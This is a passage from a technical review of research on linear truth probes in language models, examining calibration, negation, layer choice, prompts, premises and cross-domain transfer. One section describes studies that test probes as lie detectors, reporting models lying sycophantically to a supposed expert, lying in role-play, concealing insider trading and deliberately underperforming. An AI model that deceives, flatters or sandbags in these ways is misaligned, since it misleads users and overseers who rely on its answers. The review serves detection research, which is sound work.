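Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, as well as how it ranks against other answers. A calibrated probe's scores give this probability, so about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right.

Bao and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error and the Brier score. For the expected calibration error, they sorted the answers by score, divided them into ten groups of equal size, and averaged the distance between each group's mean score and its share of right answers. A group with a mean score of 0.8 and 60% right answers has a distance of 0.2. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probe's score and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A probe that gave every answer a score of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25.

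Calibration error and the Brier score are needed together. If half the answers are right, a probe that gives every answer 0.5 has a calibration error of zero, because its scores match the overall share of right answers, even though they don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score penalizes this lack of separation.

Solved examples in the prompt didn't reliably improve calibration. The only clear improvement was for the SVM on TriviaQA. The SVM also did best overall, which may have to do with an extra step called Platt scaling. An SVM gives distances from the dividing plane, so Bao and colleagues fitted a curve on the training data to convert these distances into probabilities.

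They then used the SVM to filter the model's answers on TriviaQA. Of all the sampled answers, 55.29% were right. The probe accepted 80.26% of them, and 64.06% of the accepted answers were right. The gain of nearly nine percentage points is real, but it helps to see what happened to each group (calculated from these three figures):

- Among right answers, the probe accepted about 93%.
- Among wrong answers, it also accepted about 65%.

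The filter was right in about 67% of cases, compared with 55% for accepting everything. At a cut-off of 0.5, it removed only about a third of the wrong answers, so a user who treated "accepted" as "true" would still be wrong more than a third of the time. A stricter cut-off would remove more wrong answers but also some right ones.

Bao and colleagues also tested the probes on questions whose answers depend on a passage in the prompt and on summaries of news articles, and the probes generalized to both. These tasks involve a different kind of truth, since an answer can be faithful to a passage that is itself false. The true and false news summaries came from two separate collections, so a difference in style could have helped the probes tell them apart.

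### Wrong examples and longer conversations

On MMLU, some prompts contained five correctly solved examples, while others contained two correct examples followed by three wrong ones. The probes performed almost identically with both. Bao and colleagues conclude that a probe's score reflects whether the final question-answer pair is true, and that the earlier pairs serve as context. Burns and colleagues had found something similar for CCS, which stayed accurate when wrong examples made UnifiedQA's answers less accurate.

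This is the desired behaviour for checking facts. It is less clearly right if a probe is supposed to show what the model takes to be true in context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out that a sentence can set up a counterfactual scenario, and a reader should then judge the next sentence within that scenario. For inputs of several sentences, it recommends testing whether the truth values fit together logically. Three wrong exam answers in a row might be mistakes to ignore or a sign that the prompt calls for wrong answers, and we can't tell from a probe's steady scores which way the model took them.

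Focusing on the final pair is a weakness when the falsehood comes earlier. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* used conversations written in advance from true and false statements, in three short formats, and presented them to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. The probes failed when unrelated small talk followed the false reply. TTPD had the same problem, as did probes trained on short conversations instead of statements, so a mismatch between statements and conversations can't be the main cause. Ending the prompt with a request to think about truth and lies helped, but it slightly lowered accuracy on some short conversations. A closing request to count letters helped less, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from making every prompt end the same way. The accuracies also depend on subtracting the average activation of each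 format and topic, which is impossible for a single conversation.

Both sets of results suggest that the activation at the last token mostly reflects the most recent claim. The last-claim probe is therefore a realistic possibility for compound statements too, which is another reason to compare conjunction scores with 0.79.

### Whether the model is at fault

A language model could handle negation well in some constructions and badly in others, without having a general representation of what "not" does. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, found this in small transformers, the type of network that language models use. They trained the networks from scratch on logical formulas with up to five variables. Given a formula such as "not a, and (b or c)", the network had to produce values that make it true, such as a false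 and b true. The standard transformer succeeded on 94% of new formulas.

Langedijk and colleagues then removed one pattern at a time from the training data and tested whether the networks could still handle it. They replaced "not (A or B)", for example, with the equivalent "not A and not B", so the formulas kept the same solutions. Transformers trained without "not" in front of the variable b performed almost as well as before, but those trained without "not" in front of an "and", an "or" or an exclusive "or" failed even on very short formulas. For "not (a or b)", one gave a solution with a true and b false, although both have to be false. Two other kinds of network did better on some of these patterns, but none solved "not (a or b)".

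Langedijk and colleagues conclude that transformers learn negation separately for each logical operator rather than forming a unified representation of it. This makes it more plausible that a language model could have no consistent truth direction across negation for a probe to find, as Bao and colleagues claim for the weaker models.

The support is indirect, however. These transformers have about 1.8 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the smallest Llama model here, and they never processed any English. They also failed only on patterns missing from their training, whereas a language model has been trained on many negated sentences. The pattern most like "Paris is not in Japan" is the negated variable, which the transformers handled well. They had difficulty with patterns that correspond to sentences like "It is not the case that Paris is in Japan or in Germany", and Bao and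 colleagues tested no negated compounds.

Better evidence that the model plays a role comes from cases where only the model changes, such as the eight-model comparison and Laubrock's tests of OLMo 2 and Apertus before and after the first stage of assistant training.

But changing only the training data can also make a probe generalize, as it did when Bürger and colleagues added negated statements. Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on the same affirmative statements and showed that the choice of classifier matters little. They didn't test the effect of changing the training statements, which is what Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation is mostly about.

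The choice of layer also matters. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, which they chose with the same measure of separation as Bürger and colleagues. In Llama-2-7B, this measure peaked clearly only for Spanish translations and stayed low at every layer for the other topics. That fits Bao and colleagues' view that the model has no consistent truth direction, but a low value doesn't rule out a direction that separates the statements well but accounts for little of the total variation. Poulis and colleagues offer rival explanations for uneven transfer, including the layer and the difficulty of the task.

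## Poulis, Crovella and Terzi: layers, instructions and harder statements

Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues mostly drew their conclusions from one layer per model. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer and found that the choice of layer can reverse the result on negated statements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements classifies negated ones almost perfectly backwards in the early layers, but classifies them well from the middle layers on.

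Poulis, Crovella and Terzi also found that asking the model whether a statement is correct changed the truth direction. Probes that handled negation and conjunction failed on harder statements that required counting more than two cities.

### Nine tasks

Poulis and colleagues ranked their tasks by the number of steps needed to check a statement. The factual tasks are all about which country a city is in, so the harder ones need more steps but not a different kind of knowledge.

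| Task | Example or description | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | The city of Boston is in the United States. | 1,594 |
| Negation | The city of Boston is not in Australia. | 1,594 |
| Conjunction | two city statements joined by "and" | 1,594 |
| Two-city count | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 2,000 |
| Five-city count | the same with a list of five cities | 2,000 |
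| Double count | counts for two countries over a list of six cities | 2,000 |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1,000 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 1,000 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 1,000 |

In the false equations, the stated result is off by 1 to 10, so a rough estimate isn't enough to spot the error. The four models are assistant versions of Llama and Gemma 2 with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless another model is named.

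When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same task, the probes became almost perfect in the early to middle layers for single facts, negations, conjunctions and two-city counts. For arithmetic and the longer counts, this happened only in much later layers. The separation measure that Bürger's and Bao's teams used to choose a layer also peaked at different layers for different tasks, so no single layer was best for all of them.

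### From inversion to transfer

From layer 8 on, a probe trained on single facts is nearly perfect on other single facts, but its AUROC on negations is about 0 throughout layers 4 to 10.

To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along t_G, the general truth direction, and how much lies along t_P, the polarity-sensitive one. They isolated this variance with the same subtraction and averaging that Bürger and colleagues used.

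These shares can go straight into the formula derived earlier, in which the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If the two vectors are perpendicular, each share is the vector's squared length divided by the same total. (Poulis and colleagues don't make this calculation.)

| Layer | Share of t_G | Share of t_P | Difference | Prediction for negated statements |
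|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.09 | about 0.38 | −0.29 | inverted |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 | chance |
| 16 | larger than t_P's | falling | positive | correct |

The formula therefore predicts the inversion, its end and its rough size. At layer 7, the gap on affirmative statements is proportional to 0.09 + 0.38 = 0.47 and the reversed gap on negated statements to 0.38 − 0.09 = 0.29, so the reversed gap should be about 62% as wide. A gap that wide can produce an AUROC near 0 if scores within each group don't vary much.

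The sign of the prediction doesn't depend on the vectors being perpendicular. If the cosine of the angle between them is c, each share also includes c² times the other vector's squared length. The difference between the shares is then multiplied by 1 − c², which makes it smaller but doesn't change its sign. A bigger uncertainty is that, even at layer 12, about a third of the truth-related variance lies outside both directions, and a logistic regression probe may use some of it.

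Poulis and colleagues' conclusion that probes in early layers mainly capture sentence polarity is misleadingly worded. A probe that detected only whether a sentence contains "not" would give all the negated statements the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0 requires a probe that ranks every false negated statement above every true one, as it would if it tracked whether the city and country belong together.

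The inversion also shows that the early layers already contain enough information to classify negations, because reversing the probe's sign would make it almost perfect. But those layers may not represent whether a negated statement is true, since a probe trained only on negations could score perfectly by labelling mismatched cities and countries "true". Good results on negations alone are therefore no better evidence of a truth representation than good results on affirmative statements alone.

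### Earlier studies and the crossover

Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to the model here. In their plots, true and false negated statements overlapped along the direction learned from affirmative ones, as the formula predicts when t_G and t_P are equally long. They might have reported complete inversion if they had used layer 7, and found little to explain if they had used layer 16.

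Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional truth subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions. The shares support this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Bürger and colleagues found the same plane in six models, but in each they examined a layer at or near the one with the widest separation. Choosing layers this way could have selected the same transitional stage in every model. But the two studies have no model in common, so t_P may not fade in the later layers of all six.

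The layer also matters for Bao and colleagues' claim that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and its instruct version at layer 13. In both models, probes trained on affirmative statements passed on four of six topics. If t_G and t_P are about equally long at those layers, the AUROC on negations will be close to 0.5, and small differences between topics will decide which ones pass. Passing on four of six topics would then be unsurprising, and it would be little evidence about whether the model has a shared truth direction a few layers later.

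For Llama-3.1-70B, they used layer 33 of 80, which is only slightly deeper in relative terms. Perhaps t_G overtakes t_P earlier in the larger model, and layer 33 is already past that point. Capability would then affect how early in the network the shared direction becomes dominant, rather than whether the model has one. Repeating Bao and colleagues' test at every layer would help separate these explanations.

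Poulis and colleagues treat the inversion that Levinstein and Herrmann found as the same failure, but probing too early a layer can't explain it. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52 to 60 of the 60-layer LLaMA 30B, far past the point where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovers, and their classifier was still right on only 37% of negated facts at layer 52. Either t_P stays dominant much longer in LLaMA 30B, or something else went wrong in its last layers.

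### Using a later layer instead of negated training statements

For city statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a researcher can skip negated training statements and probe deeper instead, because negation stops being a problem in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues also report strong transfer among single facts, negations and conjunctions in all four models. The transfer to conjunctions is weaker evidence of a truth direction than the transfer to negations, since a probe that counted correctly matched city-country pairs would rank every true conjunction above every false one.

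But the middle of the network isn't always deep enough for a direction learned from affirmative statements to work on negated ones. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found that at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, such a direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements about new facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, learned from both forms, reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

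The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If the two are equally long, the squared length of t_P is about 2.4 times that of t_G, and the formula again predicts inversion. This result comes from only one small model, but it shows that "use a middle layer" isn't a safe rule.

Vicidomini chose layer 14 using affirmative statements, as anyone without negated ones would have to do. The main practical objection to relying on depth is that you can only check that the inversion has ended by testing on labelled negated statements, and if you have those, you can train on them too. Balanced training removes t_P from a mean-difference probe at any layer, and a deeper layer may leave a stronger t_G, so it makes sense to combine them. Long and colleagues trained on both forms at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their accuracy on simple statements peaked around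 layer 14, shortly after the crossover.

Balanced data help only if the method uses the truth labels in the right way. Vicidomini also tried a method that finds the direction along which paired true and false statements differ most, ignoring which statement is true. When affirmative and negated pairs were mixed, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G.

Bürger and colleagues' equation explains the result. The t_P terms of affirmative and negated pairs cancel only when the method subtracts false from true in every pair. A method that doesn't use which statement is true also doesn't use the sign of each difference, so the t_P terms don't cancel. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, such a method finds the longer of the two.

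### Asking whether a statement is correct

In the experiments so far, the model received only a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes on the activations at the last token.

For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the new probes were still almost perfect by the middle layers. For equations with one or two operations, performance with bare statements jumped at a particular layer, but with the question it rose gradually and peaked only in the final layers. Probes for three-operation equations and for the longer city counts did worse with the question than without it. Asking the model to check a statement therefore doesn't necessarily make the statement's truth easier to read from the model's activations.

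The directions learned with and without the question had low cosine similarity. Probes trained on bare statements generally did worse on the same statements inside the question prompt. Single facts and negations were a partial exception, where the probes scored poorly in a few layers but recovered in later ones. A probe trained on bare statements could therefore lose accuracy in a question-and-answer setting even if the topic and logical form stay the same.

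In the Llama models, the question also helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to city statements. These probes transferred poorly without it, but classified single facts, negations and conjunctions almost perfectly when it was included. In the Gemma models, the clearest gain was for probes trained on counting and tested on simpler city statements, so a prompt's effect may not carry over to another model family.

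Several control prompts help to identify what caused the change:

- Ending the prompt with "Answer." instead of "Answer:" made almost no difference, so the colon wasn't responsible.
- Keeping the question but dropping the word "Answer" gave directions close to those for bare statements.
- Replacing the question with a nonsense phrase or "Read the following sentence." while keeping "Answer:" changed the directions less than the real question did. It didn't improve transfer between tasks.

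So the full effect needs both a request for a judgement and a cue to give it. This may be because the last token's activation then reflects the answer the model is about to write, though Poulis and colleagues don't test this. "Yes" is the right answer to both a true equation and a true statement about a city, so a probe that detected an upcoming "yes" would transfer easily from arithmetic to geography.

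One of their other prompts is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. In it, they ask whether the model is able to evaluate the truthfulness of the statement. A literal answer could be "yes" whether the statement is true or false. Yet the resulting directions were close to those from "Is the following correct?" and from a prompt requesting TRUE or FALSE. Either the probes detect something more general than the next word, or the model treats all three prompts as requests for a verdict.

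The difference matters for lie detection, because a probe that detects the planned answer would fail when the model plans to lie. Long and colleagues could predict the instructed answer under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, but they trained a separate probe for each. When the instruction is to answer falsely, the target label is the truth value reversed, and a linear probe can fit it by changing sign. Training a probe under honest instructions and testing it under deceptive ones would be more informative. If its outputs flipped along with the model's answers, it would be tracking the answers.

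### Counting and arithmetic

A probe trained on two-city counts is almost perfect on new two-city counts, but its AUROC on five-city counts is 0.57, close to chance. A probe trained on five-city counts reaches 0.82, so the activations contain information about these statements that the two-city probe doesn't use. But 0.82 is still well below the near-perfect scores on single facts, negations and conjunctions, so training on five-city counts recovers only part of the loss.

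Poulis and colleagues tried lists of three and four cities to find where the difficulty begins. Performance dropped with three cities and only slightly further with four. They suspect that two-city statements don't require counting. To verify "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", the model only needs to check whether both cities are in France, as it would for a conjunction.

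Longer lists are a different kind of problem for a linear probe, as a short calculation that is not from the paper shows. Let k be the number stated in the sentence and m the number of listed cities that are in the country. If there are two cities and k is always 2, the statement is true when m is 2 and false when m is 0 or 1, so a probe can rank these statements perfectly by m alone.

For a longer list, the statement is true when k = m. Suppose a probe gives a statement the score ak + bm. The scores of the true cases (1, 1) and (2, 2) add up to 3a + 3b, as do the scores of the false cases (1, 2) and (2, 1). So no choice of a and b gives both true cases higher scores than both false ones. The probe needs a feature in which the model has already compared k with m, much as a probe for affirmative and negated statements needs a feature that combines association with "not".

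This would explain the poor transfer, since a probe trained on two-city counts can succeed by learning "more matching cities means true", which helps little when the stated number varies. The calculation doesn't explain why the probe trained on five-city counts reaches only 0.82. The model may often miscount, or it may represent the comparison in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

Performance declined similarly on arithmetic. Probes trained on equations with one operation did well on new equations of that kind, worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. Probes trained on two operations reached an AUROC of only about 0.65 on three.

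Poulis and colleagues plotted the layer 25 activations along each task's truth direction. True and false statements formed clear groups for single facts, negations, conjunctions and one-operation equations, but were hard to tell apart for the longer counts and equations. The truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance for single facts and about 1% for both one-operation equations and five-city counts. Of these last two, only the equations separated clearly, so a small share of variance doesn't by itself mean that a probe will fail.

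The difficulty with counting appeared in all four models, with and without the question prompt. Poulis and colleagues conclude that linear truth directions are reliable mainly when a statement can be checked by recalling facts, and that they fail when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. They suggest this could be why Bao and colleagues' probes generalized less well to MMLU exam questions. That explanation is plausible for questions that involve several steps, but MMLU also tests obscure knowledge, and the city counts don't show how much each of these contributes to the weaker generalization.

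Poulis and colleagues leave for future work the important question of how truth directions relate to the models' own performance. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can't count the German cities in a list of five, its activations may contain no correct answer for a probe to find. If it can count them, the low scores would suggest a limit of linear probes at the last token. It would be useful to compare probe scores on statements the model answers correctly with scores on those it gets wrong.

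### Premises placed before a statement

A question before a statement can change the truth direction, and other statements before it can change its score even when the direction stays fixed. Some change in the score is desirable, since evidence should affect whether a claim seems true. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten and colleagues measured how much probe scores change in response to evidence and to text that should make no difference.

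Poulis, Crovella and Terzi used school science questions, each with a proposed answer and statements that support or contradict it. They also used descriptions of pictures that the model couldn't see. Each description, or premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", is followed by a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet". The prompt states whether the premise is "correct" or "incorrect".

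Schouten and colleagues trained probes on hypotheses alone or on hypotheses preceded by premises marked "correct". The table shows the average scores that logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B gave to hypotheses that follow from their premises. Each row uses the layer where that probe was most accurate.

| Material | Premises in training | No premise | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" |
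|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | no | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Science | yes | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Pictures | no | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pictures | yes | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Supporting premises raised the scores, even for probes trained without premises, and contradicting premises lowered them. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe was unaffected by the premises and still did better than chance, so choosing a different layer wouldn't give a probe that assesses the hypothesis independently of the premises.

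The results were worse for premises marked "incorrect". If a premise supports a hypothesis, learning that the premise is false should lower the hypothesis's probability or leave it unchanged, but the score went up in all four rows.

The scores on the science questions may be excusable, because the premises are true facts about the world, such as New York being in the northern hemisphere, and a model might disregard the word "incorrect" and rely on what it learned in training. But it has no independent knowledge of the pictures, and the scores there rose much more, to 0.81 in the last row. Some rise may be reasonable, because a description can be incorrect in one detail and otherwise accurate. A simpler possibility is that "children" and "water" are associated with "wet" whether or not the description is correct, which would be the association problem again, now spread over two sentences.

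Schouten and colleagues also tested premises that should have no effect. They replaced the real premise with an unrelated one or with random letters, and divided the change in score by the change the real premise caused. For most probes trained without premises, this ratio was close to 1, so random letters changed the score about as much as relevant evidence did. Training with premises reduced the ratio to roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The larger Llama-2-13B wasn't consistently better.

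In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version distinguished more sharply than the base version between premises marked "correct" and premises negated with "incorrect". Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when it would otherwise represent them as false. A probe on such a model may therefore be detecting whether the prompt presents a statement as true.

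Context can also rotate the truth direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth vectors with and without relevant background text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two were almost perpendicular in the early layers, began to converge around layer 9 and were closest near layer 15, but never became identical. Text that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the vector more than text that agreed with it.

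These vectors may not measure truth alone. Adarsh and colleagues obtained each one by telling the model to support a statement in one prompt and refute it in another, so the difference between the two activations also reflects which of the two the model was told to do. Still, the layers where context matters least are close to those where Poulis and colleagues found good transfer to negation.

In a final experiment, Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of affirmed science premises towards "false" along a probe's direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, and measured how the score of the hypothesis that followed changed. Scores fell for hypotheses that the premises supported and rose for those they contradicted, as expected if the model uses this direction to draw inferences. The largest change was about ten percentage points, so the direction is probably only one of the ways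 a premise affects what follows it.

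## Ying and colleagues: how far a shared truth direction extends

Most of the statements so far have been plain facts about geography, science or numbers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes trained on one kind of truth also work on others, such as definitions, ethics and events in fiction, and whether they detect lies. The probes transferred well between kinds of truth but did little better than chance on two kinds of lie.

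Ying and colleagues hypothesize that a model has many truth directions that differ in generality. Some separate true from false statements in only one domain, some in several and some in all. A probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of these directions, so it can fail in other domains even if the model also has a general direction. They propose that this reconciles claims of a universal structure, such as Bürger and colleagues' two-dimensional one, with studies that found a separate direction for each task.

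The hypothesis is hard to refute because almost any pattern of partial transfer would fit it. The more important questions are how general the most general directions are and whether they represent truth at all.

### Five types of truth and three kinds of opposite

Ying and colleagues had Google's Gemini-3-Pro write true claims of four types and then turn them into false ones. After removing ambiguous claims by hand, they had about 600 true and 600 false claims of each type.

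| Type of truth | True claim | False claim | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. | quantity |
| Definitional | Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O. | Water is a chemical compound with the formula CO₂. | information |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. | quantity |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. | "not" |

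Each of the four types contains all three changes: inserting "not" or a similar word, changing a quantity, and substituting wrong information. The fifth type, ethical truth, uses 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset. The user describes an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, and the model's reply is "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". For the other types, the user asks for a fact and the claim appears as the model's reply, although the model didn't write it.

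A probe could score perfectly by detecting "not" if all the false claims were made by inserting it, or by detecting which words go together if they were all made by substitution. Mixing the changes makes both shortcuts less useful. If each change produced a third of the false claims (the paper doesn't give the shares), a probe that only detected "not" would have an AUROC of 0.67, because it would give two thirds of the false claims the same score as the true ones. A probe that only detected which words go together would reach 0.83, because it couldn't distinguish a true claim from the same claim with "not" inserted.

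But a linear probe can combine the two shortcuts. Give a claim one point for association and take one away for "not":

- True claims score 1.
- Claims with a wrong quantity or wrong information score 0.
- Claims made false by "not" also score 0.

This probe would classify Ying and colleagues' data almost perfectly without representing truth. It fails only on true negated claims, such as "Humans do not have 24 pairs of chromosomes", and their procedure rarely produces these because it starts from true claims and makes them false.

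Bürger and colleagues' equation leads to the same conclusion. Let r be the share of false claims made by inserting "not", and let μ_A and μ_N be the average activations of affirmative and negated statements. The mean difference between true and false claims is then

2t_G + 2(1 − r)t_P + r(μ_A − μ_N).

(This is a new derivation, not one from either paper.) When r is one third, two thirds of t_P remains, and the probe also picks up a component that detects "not". Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, with half of each kind true, would remove both the remaining t_P and the "not" component. So varied opposites are a better test than "not" alone, but they can't replace true negated statements.

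The ethical set partly fills this gap, because "This is not wrong" is true of a harmless action. A probe that associated "not" with falsehood would tend to misclassify such replies. Transfer from the other four types to ethics is therefore better evidence of a shared truth direction than transfer among those four.

### Transfer between types, and two kinds of lie

In the main experiments, Ying and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using activations averaged over all the tokens of the reply instead of only the last token's. They chose the layer, the kind of probe and the averaging because these gave the best transfer among the five types, so the transfer scores are probably slightly too high.

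Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other types. For instance, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical claims. The probes transferred more selectively to three existing tests of dishonesty, in which the model lies in a role-play, conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a task.

The first of two new tests covered sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice science question and recorded its answer. They then asked again, adding a message from a supposed expert who favored one answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new reply as a lie. They compared it with the model's reply to the same question when the expert favored its original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

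The second test, expectation-inverted lying, places a request to pretend to be a dishonest person before statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. False statements count as honest because they comply with the request, and true statements count as lies.

Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these lies.

The AUROC near 0.55 on the inverted statements is hard to interpret. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0, because the labels are the reverse of literal truth, and one that perfectly tracked compliance with the request would score 1. The observed score could therefore come from a mixture of the two. Transfer in the other direction also suggests a mixture. A probe trained on the inverted statements had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, so it had partly learned to label literal truth as lying.

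The sycophancy labels have a different weakness. A model that changes its answer after hearing from a physics professor may have been persuaded, in which case the new answer isn't a lie. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched in 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident of its original answer, as one would expect if it was sometimes persuaded. Ying and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only confident original answers or, in another version, only correct ones, and got similar results. Some of the remaining switches could still be due to persuasion.

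Assistant training seems to weaken the transfer. Probes trained on the types other than ethics reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. In two pairs of Qwen models, the same weakening appeared only when the researchers constrained the probe's weights more strongly.

### What a jointly fitted probe can prove

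Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains, including both kinds of lie. It scored well on every domain, about as well as the best probe trained on a single domain. They infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain recovers it only partly.

The joint probe shows that a single weighting of the activations can separate true from false statements in all these datasets, including new statements from each. This doesn't prove that the model has a general truth feature, because a sum of separate, perpendicular directions could also classify every domain, as with the probes trained on city statements and their negations.

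The transfer scores give a rough idea of how large a shared part could be. Suppose true and false claims in each domain differ by g + s, where g is the same everywhere and s is specific to the domain. Suppose also that these vectors are all perpendicular, that the specific parts are equally long, and that other variation is normally distributed and equal in all directions. If a mean-difference probe has an AUROC of 0.95 at home and 0.55 in another domain, g accounts for only about 8% of the squared length of g + s. A probe that used g alone would then have an AUROC of about 0.68. The joint probe does much better, so on these assumptions it must also be using the specific parts. (The calculation isn't in the paper.)

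The assumptions could be wrong in a way that favours Ying and colleagues. The specific parts might point in opposite directions and cancel in joint training, as t_P does in balanced training on affirmative and negated statements. Transfer would then be poor even if g were long. So their inference could be right, but they haven't shown that this cancellation happens with sycophantic lies.

The inverted statements raise a further difficulty, because the joint probe has to give a true statement a high score in an ordinary context but a low one after the request to be dishonest. A direction that does both must represent something other than literal truth, such as the XOR of truth and context, or whether the reply does what the user asked.

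To look for general directions more directly, Ying and colleagues removed the joint probe's direction from the activations, trained a new joint probe on what was left, and repeated this. They found five mutually perpendicular directions that each worked well across all the domains. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance in the others. This is good evidence for narrow directions, though a narrow direction could also be tracking a confound in one dataset. Each of the five general directions could still be a different sum of narrow ones.

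A steering experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gives some support to that reading. The researchers added each direction to the model's activations and measured the change in the log-probability difference between correct and wrong answers to factual questions. The narrow directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, whereas the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and most of the narrow directions came from factual datasets that resembled the test. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be superpositions of narrow ones, useful for monitoring a model but not for changing what it does.

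The more informative test is to leave a domain out of the joint training and see whether the probe works on that domain. Two earlier studies did this on a larger scale and reached opposite conclusions.

### Training on more than 40 datasets

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on the other eight, which covered short-answer questions, news summaries and sentence completion. Each example paired a prompt with a right or wrong answer. Many datasets came with wrong answers, and GPT-4 generated plausible ones for most of the other datasets.

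They first repeated the usual approach of training on a single dataset, TruthfulQA, using LLaMA2-7b-chat. The logistic regression probe correctly classified 82% of new TruthfulQA examples but only 54% of examples from the eight test datasets. Training on all 41 datasets raised its accuracy on those eight to 69%, and the mass-mean probe reached 70%.

The model's own verdicts on the answers were right 65% of the time, so the probe was modestly more accurate. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same data gave 78% accuracy. The mass-mean probe reached 77% on Mistral-7b, but on LLaMA2-13b-chat it was only about one percentage point more accurate than the model's own verdicts.

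Liu and colleagues found that the variety of training data mattered more than the quantity. Accuracy generally rose as they added tasks, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Marks and Tegmark's cancellation argument predicts this result.

The probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4's writing, but the results don't support this as the main explanation. The mass-mean probe averaged about 72% on the four test datasets that came with their own wrong answers and 69% on the four for which GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers. The training and test data weren't fully separate, however, because the training tasks included long-answer versions of two of the short-answer test datasets.

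Some of these tasks also probably don't measure truth. In sentence completion, the wrong answer is an implausible ending to a story, not a false claim. A direction that works on both sentence completion and quiz questions may represent something like whether a text fits its context. The 70% is therefore evidence for a fairly weak shared direction, which may represent something broader than truth.

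### Seven tasks with the model's own answers

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions from seven datasets: three of general knowledge, one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of arithmetic. Another language model compared each answer with the reference answer, and the researchers trained probes to predict whether the answer was right. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with similar results for an earlier layer and the other models.

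Probes transferred among the general knowledge datasets but generally not to biology or arithmetic. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. On average, it accepted 52% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones. With a stricter cut-off, it accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but also only 24% of the right ones. A more complex classifier with 16 small networks did no better than the linear probe.

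They also compared the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the pair with the best transfer had a similarity above 0.7. Calling these directions "near-orthogonal" is an exaggeration, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower values for three question-answering datasets in five models, with most pairs below 0.17 and none above 0.31.

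Even a low cosine can be misleading, because it weights all directions equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary. For example, two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But if the second number in each activation has a variance of only 0.0001, compared with 1 for the first, the two probes give nearly the same scores.

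Ying and colleagues therefore used a cosine that takes the variance into account. For probes w_A and w_B and test data with covariance matrix Σ, it is

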